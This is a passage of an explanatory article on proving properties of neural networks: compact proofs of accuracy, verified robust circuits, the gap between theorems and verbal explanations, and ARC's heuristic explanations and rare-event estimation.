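| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
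| Check the simpler inputs (the cubic proof) | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last row addresses the same problem as the mortgage example. If two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, taking the worst case for each part separately can give that number two different values. The refinement reduces the resulting error and doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

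Running these models on 1,000 random inputs would usually support an accuracy figure above 95.3%, but the figure would be the same whatever explanation the researcher had in mind. The guarantee from a short proof depends on the explanation, so it can be used to test that explanation.

The proofs also work when there are too many inputs to check. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes to guarantee an average accuracy of 88.4%.

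### Grading an explanation by its bound

A bound is tight if it is close to the model's true accuracy. Several of the short proofs simplify the attention scores by assuming that they depend only on the size of each number. Across the 151 models, the same proof tended to give a tighter bound when this simplification fit the model more closely. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, the closeness of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. This suggests that, for proofs of the same length, a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

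The comparison has to be between proofs that use the same amount of computation, because checking every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof, and the ones that used more understanding gave looser bounds because they also did far less computation.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against standards from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these standards into account. For example, preferring tight bounds favors accurate explanations, and preferring short proofs favors simple ones.

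The main obstacle is that the small effects of unexplained parts of a network can add up. Suppose the model scores the right answer 5 points above the alternative, and 100 unexplained parts each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, together they will usually shift the lead by about 1 point, and the right answer will almost always stay ahead. But a proof has to allow for all 100 shifting the lead in the same direction, for a total of 10 points, so it can't guarantee that the right answer stays ahead.

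Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several tables of weights. Simplifying the final product caused only a small error. When they simplified each table first, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A loose bound can therefore mean either that the explanation omits something important or that what it omits is harmless noise.

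### Rival explanations of the same networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations. In its main example, a network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

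Researchers had already published two explanations of how small networks do this. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices and converts the result back into a rearrangement. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons instead work with sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

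Stander and colleagues tested their coset explanation by intervening on the network, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a model for which that explanation could not be true and got qualitatively similar results. Passing the tests was therefore weak evidence for the explanation, though failing them might have refuted it.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both earlier observations. The matrices only swap around a small set of vectors (lists of numbers) that the network has learned. In an idealised network that works exactly this way, the right answer leads by the same margin on every input, so a single run is enough to check them all.

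The procedure first builds the idealised network from the trained weights and the explanation. For each input, it then calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network and the most that lead could shrink in the real network. If the lead is 5 and it could shrink by at most 3, the real network must be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this check.

They trained 100 networks on the task. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for all of them. The matrix explanation gave no useful guarantee either, because it leaves the multiplication step unexplained. The new explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, while checking every input took 2.20 seconds.

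That average combines two very different groups. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. For example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without either departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The researchers looked for the departures only after seeing the low bounds, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. But the failed proofs exposed a gap in their understanding that the two earlier observations had not, since all 100 networks fitted both.

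Wu and colleagues do not treat the 0% for cosets as a refutation. The coset explanation identifies something real about the neurons, and a cleverer procedure might have obtained more from it. Turning an informal explanation into a procedure takes judgement, and the researchers who did it here also had their own explanation to promote. Unlike a test that tries to refute an explanation, a compact proof is more informative when it succeeds, because a tight bound is strong evidence for the explanation while a loose one is only a reason to look further.

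### Circuits that agree with the network throughout a region

Instead of guaranteeing a network's accuracy, a researcher can prove that a circuit matches the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define an input-robust circuit as one that satisfies

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert_p \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

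Here $f_G(z)$ is the whole network's output on the input $z$, $f_C$ is the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit, $\overline{C}$, is fixed at the values $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The region $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every image within a set distance of one of a few chosen images. Nobody can test them all, because there are infinitely many.

Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, so that both receive the same input. They give this larger network to a solver, a program that checks whether any input in the region could make the outputs differ by more than $\delta$. If the solver rules this out, the circuit is robust. To save time, solvers often calculate outer limits on the outputs instead of exact values, so they may fail to certify a circuit that is robust.

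The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit still passes the check. Two versions of this search were compared, one that checked the circuit on sampled images and one that checked it with the solver.

| Images | Sampled checks: circuits robust throughout the region | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, solver | Average time with solver |
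|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the solver version were robust, but only because its search rejects any that are not. It is more informative that most circuits from the sampled version were not robust, although all of them had passed that version's own check. Adding a few parts was enough to fix this. The sampled searches took less than a second, and guaranteeing robustness took much longer.

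A circuit may also depend on the values chosen for the parts outside it. Hadad and colleagues define a second property, patching robustness, which requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance for any values the network could produce in those parts on some input in the region. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation had this property, depending on the images and the type of ablation. Testing for patching robustness still requires choosing a region, but not a single replacement value.

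Their work also shows that tests that remove parts one at a time can miss unnecessary ones. Suppose a network should output the value of $x_2$, which is 0 or 1, and a circuit has three parts. The first carries $x_2$, and the other two both carry another input, $x_1$. The circuit combines them with exclusive or, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel out and the output is $x_2$. Removing either copy alone makes the output wrong, so each looks necessary, yet the circuit still works if both are removed. Hadad and colleagues proved that if the solver checks both kinds of robustness and certain conditions hold, no set of parts can be removed from a circuit their search produces.

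### The theorem and the sentence

A proof can show that a formula describes a model, but people read the explanation in words. Suppose an auditor proves that the lender's model refuses an applicant exactly when field 7 is more than 0.4 times field 3, and the consultant states this rule in terms of debt and income. If the lender's software fills field 3 with income before tax, and applicants take "income" to mean take-home pay, the theorem is true but the explanation misleads them. The auditor can't discover this from the weights, which don't show what field 3 contains or how applicants understand "income".

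Interpretability has the same gap. The theorems about finding the largest number concern accuracy, and none of them includes the statement "the head attends to larger numbers." That explanation helped the researchers design a procedure, and a tight bound is evidence for the parts of the explanation that the procedure used. Similarly, a certificate for a circuit covers a list of neurons or filters, but it doesn't support a researcher's decision to call one of the filters a wheel detector. Another circuit may satisfy the same formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, observes that researchers often assume how readable descriptions correspond to mechanisms.

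A smaller gap is that the general argument behind the compact proofs treats numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to be able to bound the difference, but they left that work for later.

The inputs the theorem covers may also differ from those the model receives in use. A guarantee of 95.3% over all possible inputs leaves almost 800,000 of them uncovered, and a user's inputs might all be among those. Gross and colleagues note that their proofs bound the accuracy on separate groups of inputs, so a researcher can reweight the groups to match a different distribution. The guarantee may be weak, though, if the new distribution is very different. The circuit certificates cover only small changes to chosen images. A picture of a traffic sign in fog could differ from all of those images by much more than the limit, and the theorem would then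 not apply.

### Reaching larger networks

The largest networks in these studies are Hadad and colleagues' image classifiers, which include a residual network (a common design with connections that skip layers) for CIFAR-10. These classifiers are far smaller than current language models, and the researchers acknowledge that solvers remain limited for the most advanced models. Gross and colleagues studied transformers with one layer and one attention head. They say it is an open question whether their approach can work for large models, and they think the answer depends largely on whether anyone can understand those models well enough.

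Part of the difficulty is labour, since people devised each of the compact proof strategies by hand. AI systems that write proofs could do much of this work. They would help less with accumulating errors, because they can't find a short proof where none exists.

### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that estimate immediately.

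A heuristic explanation assumes that parts of the network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship, and gives a best estimate instead of a guarantee. In the example with 100 unexplained parts, it would estimate a shift of about 1 point and predict that the model answers correctly. If someone later finds that the parts tend to push in the same direction, the estimate changes. When ARC applied this approach to the models that find the largest number, the estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

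ARC grades such explanations by "surprise accounting", which adds the bits needed to state the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once the explanation is known. Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR, which gives TRUE three times in four on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
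| One half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, and OR joins them | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, but the method can grade explanations that are not proofs. It penalises vague explanations, which leave a lot of surprise, and explanations that simply list every case.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now aims to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as sampling can with the same computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible benefit with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe's probability is $10^{-18}$, so sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate it. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three conditions separately, with about 3 million runs in total. The $10^{-18}$ figure depends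 on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million.

ARC intends an algorithm to use these explanations, so they may be as large and unreadable as the network. Such an explanation could help an auditor estimate how often the lender's model makes a certain kind of error, but an applicant couldn't use it to find out why they were refused.

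ARC's main recent result is in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs, including averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation.

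The method was even better for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the research, sampling with only $N$ runs is almost useless for events much rarer than 1 in $N$. With similar computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in $N$ to within 30%.

The method does not yet work on trained networks because training creates specific patterns that it doesn't track. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, though not a full solution, on a two-layer network with only the second layer trained.

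In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, solves a certain kind of maths problem by running it, but nobody can yet predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks it very likely that such behaviour has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations is tractable. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.
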